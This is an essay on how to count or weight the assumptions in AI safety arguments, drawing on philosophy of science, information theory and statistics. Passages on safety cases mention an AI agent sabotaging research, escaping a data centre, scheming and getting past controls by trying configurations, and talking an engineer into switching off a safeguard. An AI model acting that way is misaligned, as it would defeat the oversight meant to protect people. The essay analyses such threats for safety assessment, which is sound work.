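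The closest precedent is Michael Friedman's 1974 proposal, in the philosophy of science, that science explains things by reducing the number of independent laws we have to accept as brute facts. Physicists once had three unconnected facts about gases: the Boyle-Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature; Graham's law on how fast gases diffuse; and their heat capacities. In the kinetic theory, all three follow from the claim that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, so one brute fact replaces three.

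Friedman saw that a plain count could not capture this, because anyone can join three laws with "and" and explain nothing. He also saw that any sentence is equivalent to a list of any length. His solution was to look at the evidence. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient for accepting the second. He then defined three terms:

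- A partition of a sentence is a set of sentences that are jointly equivalent to it, each of them acceptable independently of it.
- A sentence is atomic if it has no partition.
- The count for a set of sentences is the size of the smallest set of atomic sentences equivalent to it.

Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?* (2017), take "sufficient grounds" to mean evidence that raises a sentence's probability above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the evidence gives these invented probabilities:

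| Evidence | Galileo's law of falling bodies | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | Laws of mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls rolling down ramps | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Positions of the planets | 50% | 95% | 40% |

The evidence from the ramps is sufficient grounds for Galileo's law but not for Kepler's laws, and the evidence from the planets is sufficient grounds for Kepler's laws but not for Galileo's. "Galileo's law and Kepler's laws" therefore has a partition and counts as two however it is written. Now suppose that the laws of mechanics are atomic and that further evidence, such as a comet returning on the predicted date, raises their probability above 90%. Since they entail both Galileo's and Kepler's laws, the whole collection is equivalent to the laws of mechanics alone, and the count falls from two to one.

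The laws of mechanics are equivalent to the conjunction of "Galileo's law" and "if Galileo's law is true, so are the laws of mechanics". But our only grounds for the second claim might be that it follows from the laws of mechanics. In that case we can reject this way of splitting them, because the second claim is not independently acceptable.

The example also assumes that mechanics entails the other laws without extra premises. Roche and Sober point out that if each derivation needed its own, the count would rise from two to three.

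### Kitcher's objection and a repair

Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's theory allows only atomic sentences to explain anything. If a sentence has a partition, its independently acceptable consequences are together equivalent to it, so adding the sentence to them cannot lower their count. But physicists explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat by combining the Boyle-Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics. They accept these two laws on different evidence, so the combination is not atomic, and Friedman's theory implies that it explains nothing.

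Roche and Sober agree that this refutes the theory as Friedman stated it, but they think a small change saves his idea. They say that X relevantly entails Y if X entails Y and, for each non-logical term in X, some replacement would break the entailment. "The cabin is free and the car will start" entails "the cabin is free", but not relevantly, because no replacement for "car" would break the entailment. In the gas example, the entailment depends on both laws. Roche and Sober then compare X only with the independently acceptable sentences that it relevantly entails. If two laws together relevantly entail three such sentences, the count falls from three to two. A conjunction can then explain other laws, although it still cannot explain its own parts.

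Kitcher's objection matters less for counting assumptions than it did for Friedman. It shows that a sentence that counts as two can still explain something, but it doesn't show that the count is wrong.

Wesley Salmon raised the more serious worry that there may be no atomic sentences to count. For example, "Every answer the pharmacists approve is true" splits into one claim about answers they approve on weekdays and another about answers they approve at weekends. Friedman replied that our only grounds for the two halves would usually be that they follow from the general claim. He added that if someone had tested each half directly, the general claim would just summarize what we already knew.

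This reply makes the count depend on who has tested what, and Roche and Sober's new objection targets that dependence. They imagine two people who accept the same three laws, one of which entails the other two. One person has separate evidence for each law, and the other has only the evidence for the strongest. In Friedman's theory, the strongest law explains the others for the first person but not for the second. They find this unacceptable because whether one law explains another should not depend on what evidence someone has.

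The difficulty is worse for assumptions, because Friedman was counting laws that scientists already accept, whereas assumptions are not yet accepted. If the evidence is not yet sufficient for any part of a list, no part is acceptable independently of anything, so nothing on the list has a partition. Company B could then join its twenty conditions with "and", and they would count as one assumption.

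We could instead judge independent acceptability by what evidence might turn up. Roche and Sober prove that, on this version, a sentence is acceptable independently of any other sentence that it does not entail. This allows the sceptic's rain split again, since a wet day in Lisbon would establish "the pharmacists are reliable or it is raining" without showing anything about the pharmacists. Every law then has a partition, so there are no atomic sentences to count.

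Two analysts who followed Friedman's rule might therefore agree completely, but their agreement wouldn't help them. Every list of wholly unestablished assumptions would count as one assumption if they used the evidence they had, and no list would have a count if they used all possible evidence.

### Relevant parts

The rain split looks like cheating because the rain is irrelevant. Schurz (1991), in *Relevant deduction*, makes this precise. He calls a valid deduction relevant if its conclusion contains no component that we could replace with any sentence whatever and still have a valid deduction.

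The deduction "The pharmacists are reliable, therefore the pharmacists are reliable or it is raining in Lisbon" is still valid if we replace "it is raining in Lisbon" with "the moon is made of cheese". Its conclusion is therefore not relevant, and "A or C" is not a relevant part of A. "A or not C" is not a relevant part of A for the same reason, and the splits that used dice and traffic lights also fail this test.

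Schurz thinks such deductions can do harm in practice, though he does not claim they are invalid. For example, if a pharmacist knows the right dose is 100 milligrams and tells a patient it is "100 or 1,000 milligrams," the statement is true but puts the patient in danger.

In 1994, Ken Gemes similarly distinguished a sentence's consequences from its content parts. Every content part is a consequence, but some consequences are not content parts. He suggested that Friedman define atomic sentences in terms of content parts.

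The rule also has to deal with merging. Schurz and Karel Lambert used relevant conclusions to represent everything a person believes. According to Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011), their representation may include P and Q separately, but not "P and Q". If it includes "all F are G", it leaves out "all F that are also H are G".

This proposal divides "the cabin is free all weekend" into two parts, whereas the finest division had three. One of the three was "it is not booked for Saturday alone", which is equivalent to "it is free on Saturday or booked on Sunday". Since the cabin is free on Saturday, we could replace "booked on Sunday" with anything and the part would still be true, so it is not a relevant part. The other two fail in the same way. "Free on Saturday" and "free on Sunday" are both relevant parts.

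Roche and Sober are doubtful about using relevance in this way. When a reviewer suggested a similar repair for Friedman's atomic sentences, they replied that it seems ad hoc to use a special kind of entailment to count sentences. They add that a slightly different choice might make a conjunction of two separate laws count as one sentence. This warning is fair, because the choice of definition can change the count. But the ad hoc objection is weaker against Schurz, who developed his definition to solve paradoxes in several areas of philosophy, not to produce a particular count.

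### What relevance leaves open

Even with Schurz's definition, the number of parts is not always fixed. Suppose the company assumes that three checkers, Ana, Ben and Cara, always give the same verdict on an answer. This assumption has six smallest relevant parts: "if Ana approves, Ben approves", "if Ben approves, Ana approves", and the same for the other two pairs. Three of these imply the rest if they form a circle, from Ana to Ben to Cara and back to Ana. The four stating that Ana and Ben agree and that Ben and Cara agree also imply the rest. Neither list has a redundant item, so an analyst who only removes redundant items could end up with three or four. A rule to take the shortest list would give three, but the circle could run in either direction, so two analysts might still list different parts.

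Relevance is also sensitive to small differences in wording. If we write the assumption about the 500 medicines as "the pharmacists are reliable about every medicine", then "they are reliable about aspirin" is a relevant part, and the assumption splits into 500. If we write it as "every approved answer is true", the corresponding part is "every approved answer that concerns aspirin is true". We could replace "concerns aspirin" with any other description, so this part is not relevant and the assumption stays whole. An engineer would probably see no difference between the two versions.

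This rule cannot split a sentence that has no visible structure. It counts "The trained model generalises as intended" as one assumption until someone writes out what "as intended" means, so a vague author still gets a low count. The count also depends on the choice of basic terms. *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem* (Schurz and Weingartner, 2010) uses relevant elements to repair Karl Popper's definition of how close a theory is to the truth, and ends by analysing this dependence on language.

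Schurz and Lambert themselves did more than count relevant parts. According to Gijsbers, they assign a cost to each hypothesis that has to be taken as basic, and a complex hypothesis costs more than a simple one. They leave the exact costs open, so for some pairs their theory does not determine which is more unified.

Two analysts who start from the same sentences in a formal language should usually find the same relevant parts. If they start from a document in English, each has to translate it first, and the pharmacists' example suggests that one analyst could find a single part and the other 500, even if both follow the rule perfectly.

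### One way to fail, one assumption

Safety engineers divide a claim by listing the ways it could go wrong and arguing separately that each one is under control. This suggests counting one assumption for each way to fail. The rule removes the rain split without formal logic, because rain is not a way for the pharmacists to fail. It also helps readers look for weak points.

But a list of ways to fail is rarely equivalent to the claim it replaces. The debate safety case, for example, considers three ways the research agent could do serious harm: sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre. There might be a fourth, so the argument also needs a side-claim that the three cover everything, and dividing the one assumption therefore produces four.

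The covering claim can be weak or strong:

- The weak version is that the agent does no serious harm by any other route. This makes the list exactly equivalent to the original claim. But it is the original claim again for everything nobody thought of, and it is just as hard to test.
- The strong version is that there is no other route. Engineers can look for evidence about this, for instance by asking experts to find one. But it adds something to what the company assumed, because the original claim could be true even if a fourth route existed and the agent never took it.

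With the strong version, dividing a claim more finely increases both the length of the list and how much we assume. If we divide a claim in two and then divide each half in two, we get four claims and three covering claims, for a total of seven assumptions. This doesn't make the argument worse, because without the division the company had no particular reason to believe that the agent was harmless, and anyone who tried to supply a reason would eventually have needed a covering claim.

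Some divisions cover everything automatically. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) presents a partial safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots and wants an AI agent to write its code. The main claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm in the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. The paper allots half of this, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that does not. Every harm falls into one of these two categories.

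The team then divides harm without malice into scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. This division does need a covering claim, because an agent that faithfully carries out a badly written requirement has not schemed and, on a narrow reading, has not made a mistake either. The team next divides scheming into harm through the product's code and harm from the agent acting directly on RobotCorp's own systems. When they later compared the case with official guidance on human insiders, they noticed that the case ignored the influence an AI might have on employees. An agent that talks an engineer into switching off a safeguard doesn't fit clearly under either heading.

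The team's written covering claim is that each split assigns every harmful scenario to exactly one branch, so that the probabilities can be added. Scenarios with several causes go to the branch of the dominant cause, though the team says it has not tested this rule on mixed cases. Only coverage is essential for the addition, because counting a scenario twice would overstate the risk, while missing one would leave its risk out of the sum.

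A covering claim may contain more than one assumption. The RobotCorp case divides the oversight of the agent's code into four properties: coverage, independence, composition and response. The covering claim is that the four are jointly sufficient and that no two share a way of failing. The team's own table of defeaters lists this as open, with high severity. The case gives five claims for the four properties, apparently because both the checking tools and the human reviewers have to be independent.

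### A published case

Covering claims are easy to miss. The safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro left one out. Part of their argument concerns situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. They divide it into three components: knowing facts about language models and how developers train and oversee them, being able to use those facts to achieve objectives, and seeking new information about the current deployment.

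The RobotCorp team wanted to know whether a customer could reuse this argument, so they wrote out the assumptions behind each step. One is that the three components completely define situational awareness for the purposes of the case. They judged this "completeness asserted without evidence" and recorded it as a defeater. For example, they suggest that an agent might get past its controls by trying one configuration after another, without needing to understand any of them.

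The team examined four simplifications in DeepMind's case, including the completeness claim, to see whether they were close enough to the truth to be harmless. It accepted none of them, because three lacked sufficient evidence and the RobotCorp case had already replaced the fourth. The simplest count of this part of the argument would be three, one for each component, but that leaves out the assumption the team objected to.

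### How far two analysts would agree

Nobody seems to have asked two teams to divide the same safety case by the same rule and then compared their totals. The closest evidence is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the same DeepMind argument. Two people worked on both this review and the RobotCorp study, so agreement between them is weak evidence. The difference between how the reviewers and DeepMind divided the problem is more informative.

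DeepMind divides by the abilities a misaligned model would need to cause severe harm, which are both stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers divide by the route to harm. Either a current model weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a later model exploits the damage, or a model causes the harm directly. Neither division is a finer version of the other, so the two cannot be matched up item by item.

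The reviewers also had to decide what counted as failure. DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. RobotCorp's threshold for losses is $10 million. A lower threshold includes more ways to fail, so two analysts with different thresholds would get different lists even if they agreed about everything else.

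Even with the same threshold, it is often unclear whether two items are separate ways to fail. The RobotCorp team's table lists 18 defeaters, including that an AI may use strategies no human would, and that it may have non-human abilities that get it past oversight without human-level stealth. These look very similar, and a different team might have merged them and counted 17. Evidence has the same problem. The reviewers write that DeepMind's tests of stealth are "less independent than the raw count suggests", and they decline to publish numerical likelihoods, partly because these would be "highly subjective".

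The disagreement can be useful. The reviewers recommend that outsiders draw up their own list of routes to harm before comparing it with the developer's, because where the lists differ, someone has missed something. If a rule made every analyst produce the same list, comparing lists would not reveal omissions.

Analysts could get closer totals by agreeing beforehand on the boundary of the system, the definition of harm and how finely to divide the assumptions. The reviewers ask developers to provide the first two anyway. If a regulator set all three, two analysts would probably reach similar counts, much as two accountants reach similar profit figures under the same accounting standard. But another regulator could reasonably set them differently, and the same method would have a different number of assumptions.

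## The proposal to weight assumptions by content

Another proposal is to measure how much we take for granted in a list of assumptions as a whole, instead of counting its lines. This requires no agreed rule for dividing a safety argument. The more likely an assumption is to be false, the more we take for granted by relying on it, so we can measure the total using probabilities.

The weight of an assumption A is

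weight(A) = −log₂ P(A)

where P(A) is the probability that A is true and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. The unit is the bit. A certain assumption weighs nothing, one with a probability of 1/2 weighs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 weighs 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability.

### Why the total does not depend on the division

The probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the probability of B if A is true. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

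weight(A and B) = weight(A) + weight(B given A)

For a longer list, we weigh each assumption supposing that all the earlier ones are true. These weights add up to the weight of the single assumption formed by joining the whole list with "and". Equivalent lists are true in the same situations, so they have the same probability and the same total weight, however many items they contain.

In the rain split, suppose the pharmacists are reliable with probability 0.9 and, independently, the chance of rain in Lisbon is 30%. "The pharmacists are reliable or it is raining" then has a probability of 0.93 and weighs 0.105 bits. Given that, "the pharmacists are reliable or it is not raining" has a probability of 0.9/0.93, or about 0.968, and adds 0.047 bits. The total is 0.152 bits, the same as the weight of the original assumption.

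If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and we can add their weights. Two independent assumptions, each with probability 0.9, weigh 0.152 bits each and 0.304 bits together, the same as a single assumption with probability 0.81. The single assumption is better by count, but both lists have the same chance of being entirely true.

Counting assumptions can also favour the wrong method. Suppose one method assumes only that "the trained model generalises as intended". A reviewer chooses a specific reading of this vague assumption and gives it a probability of 0.5, so it weighs 1 bit. Another method has five precise, independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95. Together they weigh 0.37 bits, and the chance that all five are true is about 77%, so the second method is much less likely to have a false assumption.

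Ranking lists by total weight is the same as ranking them by the probability that everything on them is true, which is roughly what someone choosing between two methods with the same promised result wants to know. The ranking also respects entailment, because a list that follows from another can never weigh more than that list, whatever the probabilities.

Weights can also account for backup measures, which a count can't. In Coral's password system, the hash and the hard-to-guess passwords protect users even if a thief gets the file. Suppose the file stays secret with probability 0.9 and, independently, the hash and the passwords both work with probability 0.95. The assumption that either the file stays secret or the hash and passwords both work then has probability 0.995 and weighs about 0.007 bits. The plain-text system needs the file to stay secret, an assumption that weighs 0.152 bits.

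### Why the weight has to be a logarithm

Suppose we want an assumption's weight to depend only on its probability, a less probable assumption never to weigh less, and the weights of independent assumptions to add up. If f(p) is the weight of an assumption with probability p, the last property means that f(p × q) = f(p) + f(q).

We can choose the unit so that f(1/2) = 1. Then "a fair coin will land heads 15 times in a row" weighs 15 bits, and the same claim about 16 tosses weighs 16. Now take 100 independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all of them are true is about 0.0000266, which lies between the chance of 16 heads in a row (0.0000153) and the chance of 15 (0.0000305). Together they must weigh between 15 and 16 bits, so each weighs between 0.15 and 0.16. By the same comparison, each of 10,000 such assumptions weighs between 0.1520 and 0.1521 bits. The range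 keeps narrowing as the number of assumptions grows, and the only value that always stays inside it is −log₂ 0.9.

The same argument works for any other probability, so f(p) must be −log₂ p. The only choice left is the unit, and changing it multiplies every weight by the same factor, as when we convert metres to feet.

### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures

The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) reached this formula in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, when they tried to measure how much information a sentence carries. They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so it has 64 possible results. The content of a sentence is the set of results that it rules out. "Person *a* is male" rules out 32 of them, and "*a* is a young male and *b* is a young female" rules out 60.

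They turn content into a number in two ways. One measure, *cont*, is the total probability of the cases the sentence rules out, or 1 − P(A). The other, *inf*, is −log₂ P(A). "*a* is male" has a *cont* of 0.5 and an *inf* of 1 bit. If we add the independent sentence "*b* is young", *cont* rises to 0.75 and *inf* to 2 bits. By *cont*, the second sentence adds only half as much as the first, although the two are equally probable. A third independent sentence with the same probability would add only 0.125.

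Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people's intuitions about amounts of information conflict, and they kept both measures. *Cont* adds up when two sentences rule out no possibility in common, as with the parts of the finest division. *Inf* adds up when two sentences are independent. If two independent assumptions could each be false, they both rule out the case where neither holds, so *cont* does not add up for them.

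Both measures rank whole methods the same way, since both rise as the probability falls, but the choice between them affects what we say about single assumptions. If a list has two independent assumptions, each with probability 0.9, *cont* assigns 0.1 to whichever comes first and 0.09 to the other. A reader might conclude that the second assumption is safer, when the two differ only in their place on the list.

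When assumptions are not independent, their shares under *inf* also depend on the order in which they are counted, although the total does not. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give an example in which something belongs to one of 64 equally likely categories. One claim is that it is in categories 1 to 32, and another is that it is in category 1 or in categories 34 to 64. Each claim has a probability of 1/2 and weighs 1 bit. But both can be true only if the thing is in category 1, which has a probability of 1/64, so together they weigh 6 bits, not the 2 bits we would get by adding their separate weights. Whichever claim we count second weighs 5 bits, because the first rules out all but one of the 32 categories that the second allows.

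In the extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, so their joint probability is 0 and their weight is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel say of a contradiction that "it is too informative to be true". The count would still be two, as it would for two compatible assumptions.

### Popper's comparison without probabilities

Karl Popper's way of comparing claims needs no probabilities. For him, one claim says more than another if every observation that would refute the other would refute it too, and some further observations would refute only it. His example was a set of laws about the shapes of orbits. The medicines company could compare four claims about its chatbot in the same way:

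- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong for every medicine.
- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong for every painkiller.
- Fewer than 1 in 100 answers are wrong for every medicine.
- Fewer than 1 in 100 answers are wrong for every painkiller.

The claim about 1 in 1,000 for every medicine has the most content, because it is both the most general and the most precise. The claim about 1 in 100 for every painkiller has the least. The remaining two cannot be compared, since one is more precise and the other more general.

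Popper could not count the observations each claim forbids, because there are infinitely many. If a claim forbids 20 wrong doses, it also forbids each of them on a rainy Tuesday, and so on without end. He thought that any scheme for putting every claim on one numerical scale would be partly arbitrary. His comparison therefore leaves many pairs of claims unranked, just as a comparison by entailment does.

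Popper's standard differs from entailment in its treatment of claims that nobody could refute. Suppose the company adds the assumption that the chatbot has no hidden aim that it would never reveal. No observation could refute this, so by Popper's standard the longer list has no more content than the shorter one. The logarithmic weight does increase, unless the reviewer is certain that the added assumption is true. That is an advantage for safety work, which can't leave such assumptions out.

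Popper wanted scientists to choose theories that forbid as much as possible, since these are the easiest to refute and teach us the most. A company that relies on an assumption instead wants it to forbid as little as possible, because its patients will suffer if the assumption is refuted. The company wants its conclusion to be rich in content.

### How statisticians moved beyond counting parameters

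Statisticians have long had a similar problem with parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A model with more parameters can usually fit more patterns, including accidental ones that won't recur. Two standard scores for choosing between models, AIC and BIC, therefore reward a good fit and penalize each parameter. This works badly if one parameter can add as much flexibility as many.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives an extreme example, a formula with a single parameter α that can reproduce any dataset as closely as one likes:

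f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a value in the dataset, and τ sets the precision. With suitable values of α, the formula draws animals or produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

A simpler version of the trick works with ordinary decimals. The single number 0.278145 stores the values 0.27, 0.81 and 0.45 by listing their digits in order. The first two digits give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.8145, which begins with the second value, and repeating this step gives the third. The parameter is a long list written as one number, just as "and" turns a long list of assumptions into one sentence. Boué calculates that 1,000 values at 8 binary digits each need a parameter about 2,400 decimal digits long. The formula captures no pattern in the data, so it can't predict the next value.

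Parameter counts mislead in ordinary research too. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic models of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. In the first model, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its value to a person, so their effects largely overlap. In the second model, one parameter controls the curvature of the function that describes how people distort probabilities, and the other controls its height, so the model can fit many more patterns. Cueva simulated 10,000 datasets from each model. When the less flexible model had produced the data, AIC and BIC chose it only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

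Cueva's recommended score uses the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest description of the data. The first term of the length is −log P, where P is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The weight of an assumption has the same formula. The second term is a penalty for flexibility, which grows with the range of datasets that the model could have fitted well. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains this penalty as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable probability distributions in the model. The penalty was 1.88 for the less flexible model and 5.12 for the other, and the score identified the right model 99% of the time in both cases.

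Another measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes it as the largest sample size at which a theory is "never falsifiable". Boué's formula can match a sample of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

The precedent supports giving up the count, but it does not show what should replace it. Statisticians penalize a flexible model because it allows almost any data and so assumes very little, whereas a safety argument is at fault when it assumes too much. Statisticians can also calculate a model's flexibility from its equations and the design of the experiment, but no equation gives the probability that a chatbot will behave the same way after release.

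### Multiplying confidence in a safety case

Safety engineers already do similar arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building and assessing safety cases, calculates confidence in the main claim by multiplying the confidences in all the claims supported directly by evidence. This requires that those claims are independent and together entail the main claim. The paper notes that multiplying 15 to 25 "high" confidences might give only "medium" confidence. If "high" means 98%, for example, 20 such claims give about 67%.

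*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This divides into three: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Four side-claims support the steps in the reasoning.

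For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and assigned probabilities to the side-claims too. The product of all seven was about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up how far each probability falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1. Here the total was more than 1, so the method gave a confidence of 0. For an overall confidence of 95%, both methods require about 99.3% for each of the seven claims. These claims are one small part of a much larger safety case.

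They point out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score. One cause is multiplying the claims' probabilities without conditioning each on the ones before it. The three claims about the cyberattack are related because the same team and budget may affect all of them. If monitoring works well, that is some evidence that the shutdown will too.

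The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a company divides one claim into ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95 on its own. Multiplying gives about 0.60, or 0.74 bits. But if the same competent team carries out all ten, each later step might have a probability of 0.994 once the first succeeds. The correct product is then 0.95 × 0.994⁹ = 0.90, or 0.152 bits. Without conditioning, the company would seem to be assuming nearly five times as much, only because it described its work in more detail.

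Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy, according to Barrett and colleagues, is to let assessors raise the calculated confidence by a factor f, to reflect the extra confidence from many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, which makes assessments harder to reproduce and compare. They suggest explicit procedures, limits on the adjustments, or at least a written justification for each.

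If the factor rises with the number of steps, the score again depends on how finely the author divided the argument. Conditioning corrects the error caused by dependence without this problem, but assessors must then answer harder questions, such as how likely the shutdown is to work if the monitoring has worked.

Even with correct conditioning, the detailed argument may weigh more than the claim it supports. A list of assumptions that entails a conclusion can't be more probable than the conclusion, so no such list weighs less than the conclusion alone. Alice, who assumed that nobody could forge her signatures, would therefore do at least as well by weight as a designer who proved the same scheme secure by assuming that factoring is hard.

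So we shouldn't use weight to compare a detailed argument with a bare assertion of its conclusion. The detailed argument gives a reviewer reasons to change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer gives the claim about seven days a probability of 0.3, then reads the full argument and gives a probability of 0.8 to all seven of its parts being true together. Since the parts entail the claim, the reviewer must now give the claim a probability of at least 0.8. Reading the argument has reduced the claim's weight from 1.74 bits to at most 0.32.

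Another method counts doubts, called defeaters, instead of assigning probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the "Baconian probability" proposed by Goodenough and colleagues, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. A safety case at 16|18 has two open doubts. The count is useful for tracking work, but it doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. An author can also improve the ratio by splitting a resolved doubt into several.

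### Whose probabilities?

The most serious objection is that a weight is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose method X has one assumption, that human judges are reliable, and method Y has two independent assumptions about training, with agreed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Y weighs 0.47 bits. X's developer gives X's assumption a probability of 0.9, so X weighs 0.15 bits and looks better than Y. An outside reviewer, whose arithmetic is also correct, gives it 0.6, so X weighs 0.74 bits and looks worse.

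Carnap and Bar-Hillel tried to avoid this by using logical probabilities, which come from a rule for distributing probability over all possible states. The simplest rule gives every state the same probability. But under that rule past cases are not evidence about future ones, so a thousand correct answers from a chatbot would not make the next one any more likely to be correct. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore considered the rule inadequate for ordinary science and recommended rules under which past cases do count as evidence, though someone still has to choose among those rules.

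Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates reproducible by using language models as the experts in a variant of the Delphi method. In that method, experts on a panel give estimates, then revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Others can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, but this does not make the answers correct, and the models may all overlook the same things.

The objection is weaker where there is a track record. For example, most people who see how the pharmacists did on the 1,000 planted wrong answers will give similar probabilities. The objection is strongest for claims about systems that do not exist yet, where experts disagree widely.

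Even rough probabilities can sometimes settle a comparison. The method with five assumptions at 0.95 was better than the method with one vague assumption at 0.5, and it stays better as long as the vague assumption's probability is below about 0.77. Two reviewers who give that assumption 0.3 and 0.7 should therefore choose the same method. Stating the probability at which the ranking would reverse is more useful than reporting weights to three decimal places.

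### The weak assumption inside a total

A total weight also doesn't show which assumption is weakest, although *Assurance 2.0* describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon. One assumption with probability 0.5 weighs 1 bit, and ten independent assumptions with probability 0.933 each also weigh 1 bit together. In the first case the developers know what to work on, but in the second, making any one assumption certain would raise the chance that all ten are true only from 50% to about 54%.

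The obvious answer is to publish each item's weight beside the total. For the debate safety case, a reviewer who agreed with the commenter on exploration hacking would put most of the weight on that item.

But the weight of each item still depends on how the assumptions are divided. If the assumption with probability 0.5 were split into ten parts, each with probability 0.933 given the earlier ones, the total would still be 1 bit, but no item would stand out. A reviewer who looked only for the heaviest item would miss the problem. To find it, the reviewer would have to ask whether the ten parts could all fail for the same reason.

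## Whether there is a right vocabulary in which to count

Whether ten assumptions could all fail for the same reason can depend on the words used to describe the reasons. The rule of relevant parts also depends on a choice of basic terms, as does any measure of content that counts the situations a claim excludes. Defenders of these repairs must therefore believe that some terms are better to count in than others. The best-known argument against this belief is a weather example that the philosopher David Miller published in 1974.

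### Miller's weather

Miller was responding to philosophers who wanted to say when one false theory is closer to the truth than another. One of them, Pavel Tichý, had proposed counting a theory's mistakes about a few basic features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives an example in which the features are hot, rainy and windy, and today's weather is all three. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still contains three, so the first seems closer to the truth.

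Miller then defines two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so no information is lost. But the mistakes change:

| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
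| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecast that was worst is now the best of the three false ones.

Logic alone doesn't determine which words are basic. Miller built the new words out of the old ones, but that doesn't show that the new words are artificial, because someone who grew up with them could build ours in the same way, by defining "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

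### The same reversal for assumptions

Suppose two alignment methods produce chatbots X and Y, and the safety argument for each assumes that its chatbot is accurate in hospitals, in pharmacies and in homes. "Accurate" means that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers state a wrong dose. After release, X is inaccurate only in hospitals, and Y is inaccurate everywhere. One inspector lists accuracy in each setting as a separate assumption. Another lists accuracy in hospitals, and then lists as assumptions that pharmacies match hospitals and that homes match hospitals, where two settings match if the chatbot is accurate in both or inaccurate in both.

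| Assumption | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate in hospitals | Fails | Fails |
| Accurate in pharmacies | Holds | Fails |
| Accurate in homes | Holds | Fails |
| **Failures, in accuracy terms** | **1** | **3** |
| Accurate in hospitals | Fails | Fails |
| Pharmacies match hospitals | Fails | Holds |
| Homes match hospitals | Fails | Holds |
| **Failures, in matching terms** | **3** | **1** |

The two lists are equivalent, because a chatbot that is accurate in hospitals and performs the same elsewhere is accurate everywhere. Each list has three logically independent assumptions, and each inspector applied one list to both chatbots.

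The matching terms are also much less strange than "Minnesotan". A developer who tests a system in one setting and argues that the results will carry over to others makes assumptions about matching, which AI researchers discuss as generalisation. Patients would care more about accuracy, since Y gives them wrong doses in three places and X in only one. An engineer looking for the cause might prefer the matching terms, because Y may have a single fault that shows up everywhere.

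Switching between these vocabularies does not change how many situations a claim excludes. Both distinguish eight situations, and "accurate everywhere" excludes seven of them. But a regulator whose only term is "fit for sale", meaning accurate everywhere, distinguishes two situations, and the same claim excludes one. If we treat all situations as equally likely, the claim weighs 3 bits for the inspectors and 1 bit for the regulator. The logarithmic weight does not depend on the vocabulary if a reviewer estimates the probability from evidence, because rewording a claim does not change how likely it is to be true.

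### Lewis on natural properties

Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar puzzle about evidence. In a version of his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examined it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are blue. We all expect those emeralds to be green, but it is hard to say why without assuming that "green" is the better word.

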